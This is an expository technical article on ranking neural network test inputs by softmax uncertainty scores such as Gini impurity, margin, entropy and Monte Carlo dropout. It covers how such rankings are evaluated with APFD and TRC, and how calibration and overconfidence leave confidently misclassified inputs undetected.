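# Uncertainty-based fault detection for neural networks, and the misclassified inputs it misses

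## How test inputs are ranked by a model's uncertainty

Uncertainty-based fault detection is a method for testing neural networks that sort inputs into classes, such as photographs by what they show or film reviews by whether they are favourable. A tester runs the network on a large collection of unlabelled inputs and computes a score from each output, meant to show how unsure the network is. The tester then gives the highest-scoring inputs to human labellers, expecting these inputs to include most of the network's mistakes. The method takes almost no work beyond the labelling. However, it misses misclassified inputs with low scores, because nobody labels them, and labellers also spend time on high-scoring inputs that the network classified correctly. The ranking depends on the formula used for the score, and the few formulas in common use are short.

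### The labelling problem

Running a trained network on a new input is quick, but finding out whether its answer was right usually takes a person. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of millions of images in more than 20,000 categories, which more than 49,000 workers from 167 countries took about nine years to label. Unlabelled inputs are easier to collect, because a deployed system can record whatever its users send it. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) points out that with enough users the recordings become hard or impossible to process. Some labels need several experts to agree. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) notes that even executing a test is expensive when it runs on a flight simulator or a real car.

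The available people can label only a small number of inputs, called the labelling budget. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs on test sets of 5,614 to 25,000, which is never more than 4% of the data. Test selection is choosing which inputs to label. When the aim is to find mistakes, the ideal selection of a given size is the one on which the network's accuracy is lowest. Test prioritization aims to order the whole collection, without using any labels, so that the mistakes come early. The tester can then select inputs from the top of the ordering up to the budget, and can stop labelling early having already covered the highest-ranked inputs.

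Testers may select inputs to find mistakes, to estimate the network's accuracy on the whole collection, or to get labelled examples that will improve the network when they retrain it. One selection may not serve all three purposes. For example, a selection rich in mistakes is a bad sample for estimating accuracy.

Researchers call a model's mistake a "fault", but they use the word in two senses. Most often, a fault is a test input whose predicted label differs from its true label. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) defines it this way, and Weiss and Tonella likewise count every misclassified input as a separate fault. Aghababaeyan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues instead follow ordinary software testing, where a fault is a defect in the program and a failure is the misbehaviour it causes. They define a fault as the shared cause of a group of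 wrong predictions. Because a network has no faulty line of code to point to, they estimate these causes by extracting features from the misclassified inputs, clustering them, and counting each cluster as one fault.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that different clusters are distinct faults, and they have some evidence for this. They retrained a network on 85% of the inputs in one cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy rose by 67 percentage points on the rest of the same cluster and by 21 points on the others, on average over three clusters. Because the other clusters also improved a fair amount, the faults may be only mostly distinct. The common measures of success nevertheless count each misclassified input as one fault.

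### From the network's output to a score

A classifier for $C$ classes ends in $C$ raw numbers, $v_1$ to $v_C$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{v_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_i$, and that value is its confidence. Softmax guarantees only that the $p_i$ are positive and sum to 1, so $p_i$ need not equal the probability that the input belongs to class $i$, although people usually read it that way.

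If someone gradually alters an image of a 4 until the network classifies it as a 9, the two classes have the same probability at some point along the way. The inputs at which the predicted class changes make up the decision boundary, which *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) describes as the regions where confidence is equal between two or more classes. Much of the reasoning behind uncertainty scores concerns how close an input is to this boundary.

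An uncertainty score turns the softmax vector into a single number that is high when the network seems unsure. Write $p_{(1)}$ for the largest probability in the vector and $p_{(2)}$ for the second largest. The simplest score subtracts the confidence from 1:

$$U_{\max} = 1 - p_{(1)}$$

*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) ranks inputs by the maximum probability itself, lowest first, which gives the same order. Weiss and Tonella call the score Vanilla Softmax and treat it as a naive baseline that more sophisticated methods should beat.

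The margin is the gap between the two leading classes. A small gap suggests that a small change to the input could change the prediction. Subtracting it from 1 again makes high values mean high uncertainty:

$$U_{\text{margin}} = 1 - (p_{(1)} - p_{(2)})$$

The ratio of the same two probabilities, $p_{(2)}/p_{(1)}$, also measures closeness to the boundary. It equals 1 when the leading classes tie and approaches 0 as the top class's probability approaches 1. Multiple-Boundary Clustering and Prioritization (MCP), which Shen, Li and colleagues present in *Multiple-Boundary Clustering and Prioritization to Promote Neural Network Retraining*, uses this ratio. MCP sorts the inputs into areas according to the boundary they lie near, with one boundary for each pair of classes the network can confuse, and then draws evenly from all the areas. If most of a digit classifier's uncertain inputs are 4s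 that resemble 9s, ranking by uncertainty alone will select mostly those, while MCP will also select some 3s that resemble 5s. *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) describes the purpose as balanced coverage without redundant picks from crowded areas.

Shen and colleagues designed MCP for retraining, which needs some examples from every boundary, but selecting inputs evenly across boundaries finds fewer faults. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a small digit classifier, MCP found an average of 57.25 misclassified inputs across the four budgets, while a plain ranking by Gini impurity found 68.75.

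Gini impurity is the score that made this style of testing popular. Feng and colleagues arrive at it through a picture of a bag of shapes. If half the shapes in the bag are triangles and half are circles, and someone draws one, puts it back and draws again, the two draws match with probability $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. If 90% are circles, they match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. The purer the bag, the likelier a match. Treat the softmax vector as the contents of such a bag, and the probability that two draws differ is

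$$U_{\text{Gini}} = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i^2$$

The vector (0.5, 0.5) scores $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, the maximum for two classes. The vector (0.9, 0.1) scores $1 - 0.82 = 0.18$, and (0.99, 0.01) scores $1 - 0.9802 = 0.0198$. Raising confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the score to about a ninth, so an input at 0.99 ranks low even if the network misclassified it.

DeepGini ranks a test set by running the network once on every input, computing this number from each output vector and sorting from high to low. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with four inputs and three classes. The vector (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.64 and comes first, followed by (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) with 0.62, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with 0.54 and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) with 0.34. They also prove that the score has a single maximum, at the vector where all classes are equally likely. Maximizing the score under the constraint that the probabilities sum to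 1 gives $-2p_i + \lambda = 0$ for every class. Because $\lambda$ is the same for every class, all the $p_i$ must be equal.

Weiss and Tonella show that the naive baseline also has that property, so the property matters less than it may seem. The margin lacks it, since (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) both reach the margin's highest possible value.

The derivation also has a small gap. Two random draws from the bag describe a classifier that picks its answer at random in proportion to $p$, but a real network always answers with the top class. If the softmax values were the true chances of each label, the network's probability of error would be $1 - p_{(1)}$, which for (0.9, 0.1) is 0.1 rather than the 0.18 given by the two draws.

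Entropy, finally, comes from information theory, where it measures the average surprise of a draw from a distribution:

$$U_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \ln p_i$$

with $0 \ln 0$ taken as 0. Like Gini impurity it uses the whole vector and peaks when all classes are equally likely. Feng and colleagues regarded the two as almost equivalent and preferred Gini because squaring is simpler than taking logarithms; they did not compare them by experiment.

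All of these scores use only the output vector, so a tester can apply them to a model that someone else built, without access to its weights, internal activations or training data. The outputs must be softmax probabilities, so the scores do not apply to a network that outputs a value such as a steering angle.

### Where the scores agree and where they part

With two classes the choice among the scores makes no difference. Let $p$ be the confidence, somewhere between 0.5 and 1, so that the other class has $1 - p$. Then

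$$U_{\max} = 1-p, \qquad U_{\text{margin}} = 2(1-p), \qquad U_{\text{Gini}} = 2p(1-p)$$

and the entropy is $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. Each of these falls steadily as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1. For Gini the slope is $2 - 4p$ and for entropy it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, both negative once $p$ exceeds 0.5. Four quantities that all fall as $p$ rises put any set of inputs in the same order. The MCP ratio, $(1-p)/p$, falls too, and yields that order within each of its areas.

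Weiss and Tonella's experiments confirm this on one of their four data sets, the IMDb film reviews, which has only two classes, positive and negative. On a measure of how early faults appear in the list, Gini, maximum probability, margin and entropy all scored 73.52% for the ordinary test set and 68.93% for a version that included corrupted text.

With three classes the orders can come apart. Compare an input for which two classes tie and the third is out of the question, (0.5, 0.5, 0), with one that has a slight favourite and two equal rivals, (0.55, 0.225, 0.225):

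| Score | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) | Ranks as more uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − maximum probability | 0.500 | 0.450 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1 − margin | 1.000 | 0.675 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Gini impurity | 0.500 | 0.596 | (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) |
| Entropy | 0.693 | 1.000 | (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) |

Maximum probability uses only the largest class probability, and margin uses only the two largest, so both rank a tie such as (0.5, 0.5, 0) as more uncertain than (0.55, 0.225, 0.225). Gini and entropy use all the probabilities, and they rank the second vector as more uncertain because its probability is spread over more classes.

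Maximum probability and margin can rank the same two outputs differently, and so can Gini impurity and entropy. The vector (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is more uncertain than (0.5, 0.5, 0) by maximum probability but less uncertain by margin. Gini impurity ranks (0.5, 0.5, 0) as more uncertain than (0.68, 0.16, 0.16), with scores of 0.500 and 0.486. Entropy reverses that order, with scores of 0.693 and 0.849, because the logarithm gives more weight to small probabilities.

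If the softmax values were the true probabilities of each class, the network would be wrong on (0.5, 0.5, 0) 50% of the time and on (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) only 45% of the time, so a tester looking for faults should label the tied input first. This supports the naive score, but only to the extent that the probabilities are accurate. In practice the choice of score seems to matter little. Weiss and Tonella found no statistically significant differences among the softmax-based scores, even on data with ten classes. This is probably because a well-trained network usually assigns almost all the probability to one or two classes, and the scores then behave much as they do in the two-class case.

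### Disagreement under dropout

Monte Carlo dropout runs each input through the network many times, whereas the scores described so far need only one pass. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any small group of them. If the tester leaves it on during testing, each pass uses a slightly different network, and the same input can receive different predictions. The uncertainty score is the amount of disagreement among these predictions.

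Ma and colleagues measure it in several ways. With $k$ passes, let $P_i(x)$ be the collection of the $k$ probabilities that the passes assign to class $i$ for input $x$. Their variance score averages the spread over the classes, and a weighted version divides by the confidence of the unaltered network, so that an input scores higher when that confidence is low:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \mathrm{var}(P_i(x)), \qquad \mathrm{Var}_w(x) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{p_{(1)}(x)}$$

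Another of their scores ignores the probabilities and looks only at which class each pass predicts. If $H_i$ is the share of passes that predict class $i$, the Kullback–Leibler score measures how far these shares are from an even spread over all classes:

$$KL(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} H_i \ln \frac{H_i}{1/C}$$

A low Kullback–Leibler score means high uncertainty. Weiss and Tonella used a simpler summary of the same predictions, the variation ratio, which is the share of passes that do not predict the most common class. For example, a model might make 50 passes over an input with ten possible classes. If all 50 predict the same class, the variation ratio is 0 and the Kullback–Leibler score is $\ln 10$, about 2.30. If 30 predict a 4 and 20 predict a 9, the variation ratio is 0.4 and the Kullback–Leibler score is about 1.63.

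Disagreement between dropout passes is different from low confidence. If fifty passes all give the same class a probability of 0.55, they all predict that class and the variation ratio is 0, but any single-pass score would rank the input near the top. Ma and colleagues compare the softmax probabilities to the distance from an input to the class boundaries, and the dropout variance to the uncertainty about where those boundaries are.

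The equivalence for two classes does not extend to dropout either. On the film reviews, the single-pass scores all reached 73.52%, while the variation ratio over 200 dropout passes reached 60.38%. Dropout was also much slower in the same study, taking 221 seconds to rank the MNIST test data, compared with about one second for any of the other scores. The tester must also choose a dropout rate. Ma and colleagues warn that a high rate damages the network and a low one produces too little variation to measure. They chose 0.2 for one of their two networks, with 50 passes.

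### How researchers measure a ranking

To compare rankings, researchers take a labeled test set, have each method rank the inputs without seeing the labels, and then use the labels to score the rankings. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) uses the two most common measures.

Test relative coverage, or TRC, applies to a fixed budget. If the tester labels $b$ inputs and finds $F_b$ faults among them, and the whole test set contains $M$ faults, then

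$$TRC = \frac{F_b}{\min(b, M)}$$

The denominator is the most faults that any method could have found. Suppose a test set contains 40 faults. A tester who labels 100 inputs and finds 30 of the faults scores $30/40 = 0.75$. With a budget of 20, a tester can find at most 20 faults, so one who finds 15 also scores $15/20 = 0.75$. Random selection finds $bM/N$ faults on average in a test set of $N$ inputs, so when the budget is below the number of faults, its expected TRC equals the network's error rate, $M/N$.

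The average percentage of faults detected, or APFD, judges the whole ordering at once. If the faults turn up at positions $TF_1$ to $TF_M$ in a list of $N$ inputs, then

$$APFD = 1 - \frac{TF_1 + TF_2 + \dots + TF_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

If a list of ten inputs has two faults, at positions 1 and 4, the positions sum to 5 and the APFD is $1 - 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80$. APFD is the area under the curve that plots the share of faults found against the share of the list examined. A random order has an expected APFD of 0.5.

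The highest possible APFD is less than 1. If all the faults come first, APFD is $1 - M/2N$, which is 0.90 in the example, and if they all come last, it is $M/2N$. For a network that errs on 30% of its inputs, the maximum is 0.85, so an APFD of 0.80 may be close to perfect. Feng and colleagues remove this effect by rescaling each value so that the worst possible order gets 0 and the best gets 1, so their figures are not directly comparable with unscaled ones from elsewhere.

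APFD ignores the labelling budget, so a method can raise its score by sorting the middle of the list well, even if the budget runs out before then. *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (2025) therefore uses TRC, which it credits to Li and colleagues (2021). It also reports the average TRC over a series of budgets, from a tenth of the number of faults to the full number. Neither measure groups faults by cause, so fifty near-identical mistakes count as fifty faults.

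### Why uncertainty displaced neuron coverage

The first methods for ranking neural network test inputs borrowed an idea from ordinary software testing, where a test that executes more of the program has more chances to hit a defect. The equivalent for neural networks is neuron coverage, which counts a neuron as covered when its output exceeds some threshold. Inputs that cover more neurons go first. Feng and colleagues found that coverage hardly distinguishes between inputs. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, 22 inputs were enough to reach the maximum coverage by one common criterion, which leaves little basis for ordering the other 9,978. Some variants assign every input the same coverage. For that test set and a small convolutional network, their rescaled APFD was 0.984 for DeepGini and between 0.023 and 0.639 for the neuron coverage criteria.

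Weiss and Tonella repeated the comparison with 100 separately trained networks for each data set and found that ordering inputs by neuron coverage was in most cases little or no better than ordering them randomly. With Zhang and colleagues' small digit classifier, selection by neuron coverage found 5 misclassified inputs on average, compared with 6.75 for random selection. Unlike the output-based scores, coverage also requires access to the network's internals.

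Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Code coverage relies on a defect being at a particular place in the program, but a network's behaviour depends on computations spread across the whole network, with no single neuron mattering much. They argue that misclassifications arise where the regions the network has learned for different classes overlap or lie close together, so testers should look near the boundaries between classes.

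## The assumption that uncertain inputs are the misclassified ones

Ranking by uncertainty depends on a hypothesis that Ma and colleagues state directly: the more uncertain the model is about a test input, the more likely it is to misclassify it. Behind the hypothesis is an argument about probabilities:

1. The softmax vector approximates the true probability of each class, given the input.
2. The chance that a prediction is wrong is therefore one minus the network's confidence in it.
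3. Labelling the least confident inputs therefore finds more faults, on average, than labelling any other selection of the same size.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from step 1 by arithmetic. Step 1 is an empirical claim that is only partly true of real networks.

### Why the conclusion follows from the first premise

Let $\eta_i(x)$ be the true probability that input $x$ has label $i$. If the network predicts class $k$, it is wrong with probability $1 - \eta_k(x)$. When the softmax values equal the true probabilities, this is $1 - p_{(1)}(x)$, and a tester who labels a set $S$ of inputs finds on average

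$$E[F] = \sum_{x \in S} \left(1 - p_{(1)}(x)\right)$$

faults. Suppose $S$ contains an input with confidence 0.9 and leaves out one with confidence 0.6. Swapping them raises the expected number of faults by $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$. The tester can go on making such swaps until $S$ consists of the least confident inputs, and after that no swap helps. The proof is for the plain score, one minus the maximum probability. With more than two classes, Gini impurity and entropy can order inputs differently, so they could only do as well or slightly worse if the first premise held exactly.

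The classical source for this reasoning is work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as statistical inference and gave separate weights to errors, correct recognitions and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), describes the optimum rule for rejecting. As *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) summarizes it, the machine rejects an example if its highest class probability is below a threshold. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$, the expected loss from predicting is $1 - \max_i \eta_i(x)$, where $\eta_i(x)$ is the probability of class $i$ given input $x$, and the machine should reject whenever this loss exceeds $c$. With two classes and $c = 0.2$, it rejects when the probability of the first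 class is between 0.2 and 0.8.

A tester faces the same problem, but with a fixed number of rejections instead of a fixed penalty for each. The tester sends labellers the inputs that Chow's machine would reject, and the labelling budget determines the rejection threshold.

The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when $c = 0.2$, it doesn't matter whether a probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, since both are above 0.8. Similarly, a tester only needs the misclassified inputs to come before the cut-off, so a network with quite inaccurate probabilities could still produce a perfect selection.

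However, Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, and they usually aren't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that estimating them is especially difficult with deep networks. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) expresses the optimal rule for a model with cross-entropy loss in terms of the distance between the model's estimated probabilities and the true ones. Under that rule, the ideal selection depends partly on how wrong the estimate is for each input, which can't be determined from the estimate alone.

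### What the first premise can mean

There is some reason to expect the first premise to hold, because of how networks learn. Training usually minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite the standard result that the expected value of this loss is lowest only when the network's outputs equal the true class probabilities. For example, take a kind of input that has label A 70% of the time and label B otherwise. If the network gives A the probability $q$, its average loss is

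$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

The slope of this is $-\frac{0.7}{q} + \frac{0.3}{1-q}$, which is zero at $q = 0.7$. Any other answer costs more on average.

But that result concerns the average over all possible data, whereas a network trains on a finite set in which an image typically appears with a single label. A large network can learn to classify nearly all its training examples correctly. Guo and colleagues explain that it can then lower the loss further by becoming more confident. They observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities became less accurate, as measured by the negative log-likelihood on the test data.

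Taken literally, the first premise is also false of any network that misclassifies unambiguous inputs, which is the kind of mistake testers are looking for. Most photographs of cats, for example, have only one correct label, so the true probability of "cat" is 1. A network whose outputs equalled the true probabilities would classify every such photograph correctly and err only on ambiguous inputs.

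Testers can rely on a weaker version, called calibration, which applies to groups of inputs. A network is calibrated if, among all the inputs it classifies with a given confidence, the share it classifies correctly equals that confidence. Step 2 is then true on average at each level of confidence. Step 3 is true in a restricted form, in that no other ranking based only on confidence finds more faults on average. A ranking that also uses other information might find more.

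### Calibration, and an example with 10,000 inputs

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure how far a network is from this, researchers sort its predictions into bins $B_1$ to $B_M$ by confidence and compare the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

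$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Suppose a tester has 10,000 unlabelled inputs and can label only 1,000. The network has a mean confidence of 0.995 on 9,000 of them and 0.70 on the other 1,000, so the tester labels the 1,000 low-confidence inputs. If the network is perfectly calibrated, the tester finds about $1{,}000 \times 0.30 = 300$ faults and misses about $9{,}000 \times 0.005 = 45$.

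Now suppose the network is overconfident on the large group and is correct on only 98% of it. The tester finds the same 300 faults but misses $9{,}000 \times 0.02 = 180$ others.

| | Perfectly calibrated | Confident group 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found in the 1,000 labelled inputs | 300 | 300 |
| Faults missed in the other 9,000 | 45 | 180 |
| Share of all faults missed | 13% | 37.5% |
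| Faults that 1,000 random labels would find | about 35 | 48 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 1.35% |

In both cases, selecting by uncertainty finds more than six times as many faults as random selection. The labellers also find 300 faults in 1,000 inputs in both cases, so they cannot tell from their results whether 45 or 180 faults remain. The ECE hardly helps either, because an error of only 1.35% quadruples the number of missed faults. The gap of 1.5 percentage points applies to a very large group in which faults should have been rare.

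Real networks differ in how well calibrated they are. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network's average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. In their experiments, calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider, with batch normalization (a technique that stabilizes training), and with less weight decay (which penalizes large weights). They don't claim that these factors cause the miscalibration. Some recent networks are well calibrated. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Minderer and colleagues that this was true of the most recent non-convolutional image models.

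### How well confidence separates right from wrong predictions

A badly calibrated network can still rank inputs well, so researchers have also tested the ranking directly. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) ran an early and influential test in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained image and text classifiers and compared each classifier's maximum softmax probabilities on the test examples it got right with those on the examples it got wrong. Their main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%.

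| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Mean confidence of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 1.69% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | 4.96% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |
| IMDb, favourable or unfavourable reviews | 11.9% | 82% | 74% |
| Newsgroup posts in 15 subjects | 7.31% | 89% | 53% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.68% | 96% | 71% |

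Confidence clearly carries information about errors in every task, but it can still be high when the network is wrong. On MNIST, the network's confidence in its wrong predictions averaged 86%. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that softmax probabilities are misleading when read in isolation but useful when compared across inputs.

The high confidence of wrong predictions is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it may appear, because even a perfectly calibrated network makes some of its mistakes at high confidence. The calibrated version of the example above has 300 wrong predictions at 0.70 and 45 at 0.995. If every input has its group's mean confidence, the wrong predictions have an average confidence of 0.74, the same as Hendrycks and Gimpel measured on the film reviews. Their experiment with random noise is stronger evidence against the first premise. A classifier trained on digits had a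 mean confidence of 91% on images that contained no digit. They attribute such results partly to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns small differences between the raw numbers into large differences between the probabilities.

AUROC can also overstate how useful a ranking is to a tester, because it ignores how rare faults are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also measured precision, which here is the share of labelled inputs that turn out to be faults. On MNIST, the area under their precision-recall curve for errors was 48%, against 1.7% for random guessing. This is far better than chance, but averaged over the points at which a tester might stop, roughly half of the labelled inputs are still ones that the network classified correctly.

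### DeepGini, its replication and adversarial test data

The evidence from software testing uses APFD, but it is possible to put it on the same scale. With $M$ faults among $N$ inputs, the rescaled APFD that Feng and colleagues report is

$$\frac{APFD - M/2N}{1 - M/N}$$

This is the AUROC. In the earlier list of ten inputs, the faults are at positions 1 and 4 and the APFD is 0.80, so the formula gives $(0.80 - 0.10)/0.80 = 0.875$. Of the 16 possible pairs of a fault and a correctly classified input, the fault comes first in 14, which is also 0.875. DeepGini's 0.984 on MNIST is therefore directly comparable with Hendrycks and Gimpel's 97%, and the two are close even though the networks and the uncertainty scores differ.

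Weiss and Tonella replicated DeepGini on a much larger scale. They used four data sets, each with an ordinary test set and one extended with corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors. They trained 32,200 models, including the networks they retrained on selected inputs. The last column of the table gives the APFD of the plain softmax score converted to an AUROC. The conversion is approximate because the error rates come from only part of each test set.

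| Test set | Error rate | APFD, Gini impurity | APFD, 1 − maximum probability | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.9% | 98.22% | 98.22% | 99% |
| MNIST with corrupted images | 6.3% | 87.80% | 88.09% | 91% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 9.9% | 86.35% | 86.42% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST with corrupted images | 27.8% | 72.36% | 72.26% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.8% | 70.89% | 70.81% | 80% |
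| CIFAR-10 with corrupted images | 35.3% | 68.90% | 68.79% | 79% |
| IMDb | 16.3% | 73.52% | 73.52% | 78% |
| IMDb with corrupted text | 19.7% | 68.93% | 68.93% | 74% |

The plain score is within 0.3 percentage points of Gini impurity everywhere. This fits the argument from probabilities, in which the chance of error depends only on the confidence, not on the rest of the vector. The softmax scores beat neuron coverage by a large margin, and the difference remained statistically significant after Weiss and Tonella corrected for the 741 pairwise comparisons among their 39 methods.

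The ranking tends to be worse for less accurate networks. Hendrycks and Gimpel saw this on their image tasks. In Weiss and Tonella's data, the AUROC falls from 99% on MNIST to about 80% on CIFAR-10, where their network was wrong almost a third of the time. The AUROC also falls on every data set when they add corrupted inputs. This is a problem for testers, who most need help with weak models and unfamiliar inputs.

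Feng and colleagues got the opposite result from harder test data. When they added adversarial inputs, which are images that an algorithm has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them, DeepGini's score on MNIST rose from 0.984 to 0.991. Weiss and Tonella explain why such data make every uncertainty score computed from the network's output look more effective than it is. An attack usually makes the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, so it tends to stop soon after a wrong class overtakes the right one. The two probabilities are then still close together, which almost guarantees a high uncertainty score. Corruptions are chosen without using the network's output, and on corrupted images DeepGini's score on MNIST falls to about 0.90 on the same scale.

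Ma and colleagues found a similar effect when they correlated each uncertainty score with whether the network's test predictions were right or wrong. They used one network for CIFAR-10 and one for Fashion-MNIST, each with a validation accuracy of 92% to 93%. On the ordinary test images, the Pearson correlation for the maximum probability was 0.44 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on Fashion-MNIST, and their dropout scores did about equally well. Rank correlations were lower, between 0.28 and 0.42. They summarize the correlations as about 0.4, which they call only moderate. When they added adversarial images, the correlation rose to about 0.6, and the Pearson correlation for the maximum probability on CIFAR-10 exceeded 0.86 with each of three attacks.

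Ma and colleagues then tried adversarial images alone. For each of 100 photographs, they kept the final adversarial image, which the network misclassified, and the one from the step before, which it still classified correctly. None of the scores separated the two kinds well. They think the scores were mostly detecting the artificial noise, which both kinds of image contain. The 0.6 figure is therefore little evidence of how well uncertainty finds natural mistakes, and 0.4 is the figure to use for that.

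A correlation of 0.4 between confidence and correctness doesn't by itself count against the argument. In the calibrated version of the example with 10,000 inputs, the correlation is 0.48. It can't be close to 1 because a calibrated network is still right most of the time at a confidence of 0.70 and occasionally wrong at 0.995. In the overconfident version, the correlation is 0.39. Both values look moderate, although the overconfident network has four times as many missed faults. The AUROC distinguishes the two cases a little better, at 90% and 78%. But a tester needs labels from the confident group to calculate either measure, and uncertainty-based selection doesn't provide them.

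These results all support the claim that faults are, on average, much more common among uncertain inputs, but none of them shows that almost all faults are there. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption need not be true, since a network can give a wrong class a higher probability than the right one. They claim to detect many of the misclassified inputs, but not all of them.

### Why better calibration need not improve the ranking

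Calibrating an overconfident network does not necessarily expose its hidden faults, because calibration concerns the confidence values, while fault detection depends on their order. A network that is right on 96.55% of its inputs and reports a confidence of 0.9655 for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot rank the inputs. Conversely, if a network reports 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong, sorting its inputs from least to most confident puts every fault first, even though the network is badly calibrated.

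In the example, suppose someone discovers that the confident group is only 98% accurate and lowers its confidence from 0.995 to 0.98. The network is now calibrated, but the 1,000 inputs at 0.70 are still the least confident, so the tester labels the same inputs as before and still misses the 180 faults. More generally, applying one increasing function to every confidence leaves the order of the inputs unchanged. The tester would get a better estimate of the number of missed faults but would not find any more of them.

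The best-known correction is temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a number $T$, chosen using a separate labelled set, before applying softmax. A value above 1 lowers the confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls it the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a trained network, and notes that it never changes the predicted class. With two classes, it also keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two raw outputs, and temperature scaling divides every gap by the same number.

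With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change the order. Suppose one input has raw outputs (8, 7, 0) and another has (1.8, 0, 0). At $T = 1$ their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75, so the first ranks as more uncertain. At $T = 2$ they are 0.62 and 0.55, so the second ranks as more uncertain. The second input's confidence falls further because its two weaker rival classes together gain more probability than the first input's one strong rival. Such reversals could improve or worsen the separation between right and wrong predictions. When Zhu and colleagues chose $T$ in the usual way, temperature scaling made the separation slightly worse. Even when they used the test labels, which a real tester would not have, to choose the best possible $T$, the improvement was negligible.

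Zhu and colleagues also tested training methods that improve calibration. With a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an ECE of 4.14% and an AUROC of 90.8%. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well, cut the ECE to 1.60% and barely changed the AUROC, at 90.7%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, cut the ECE to 2.97% but lowered the AUROC to 86.9%. Label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1, lowered the AUROC to 81.9%. The drops in AUROC for mixup and label smoothing were smaller on CIFAR-100, where all three methods scored between 82.9% and 84.2%, against 85.0% for ordinary training.

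They explain the damage by looking at correct and wrong predictions separately. Label smoothing and mixup lower the confidence of both. This brings the average confidence closer to the accuracy, which improves the overall ECE, but it makes the correct predictions underconfident. The confidence levels of the two groups then overlap more than before.

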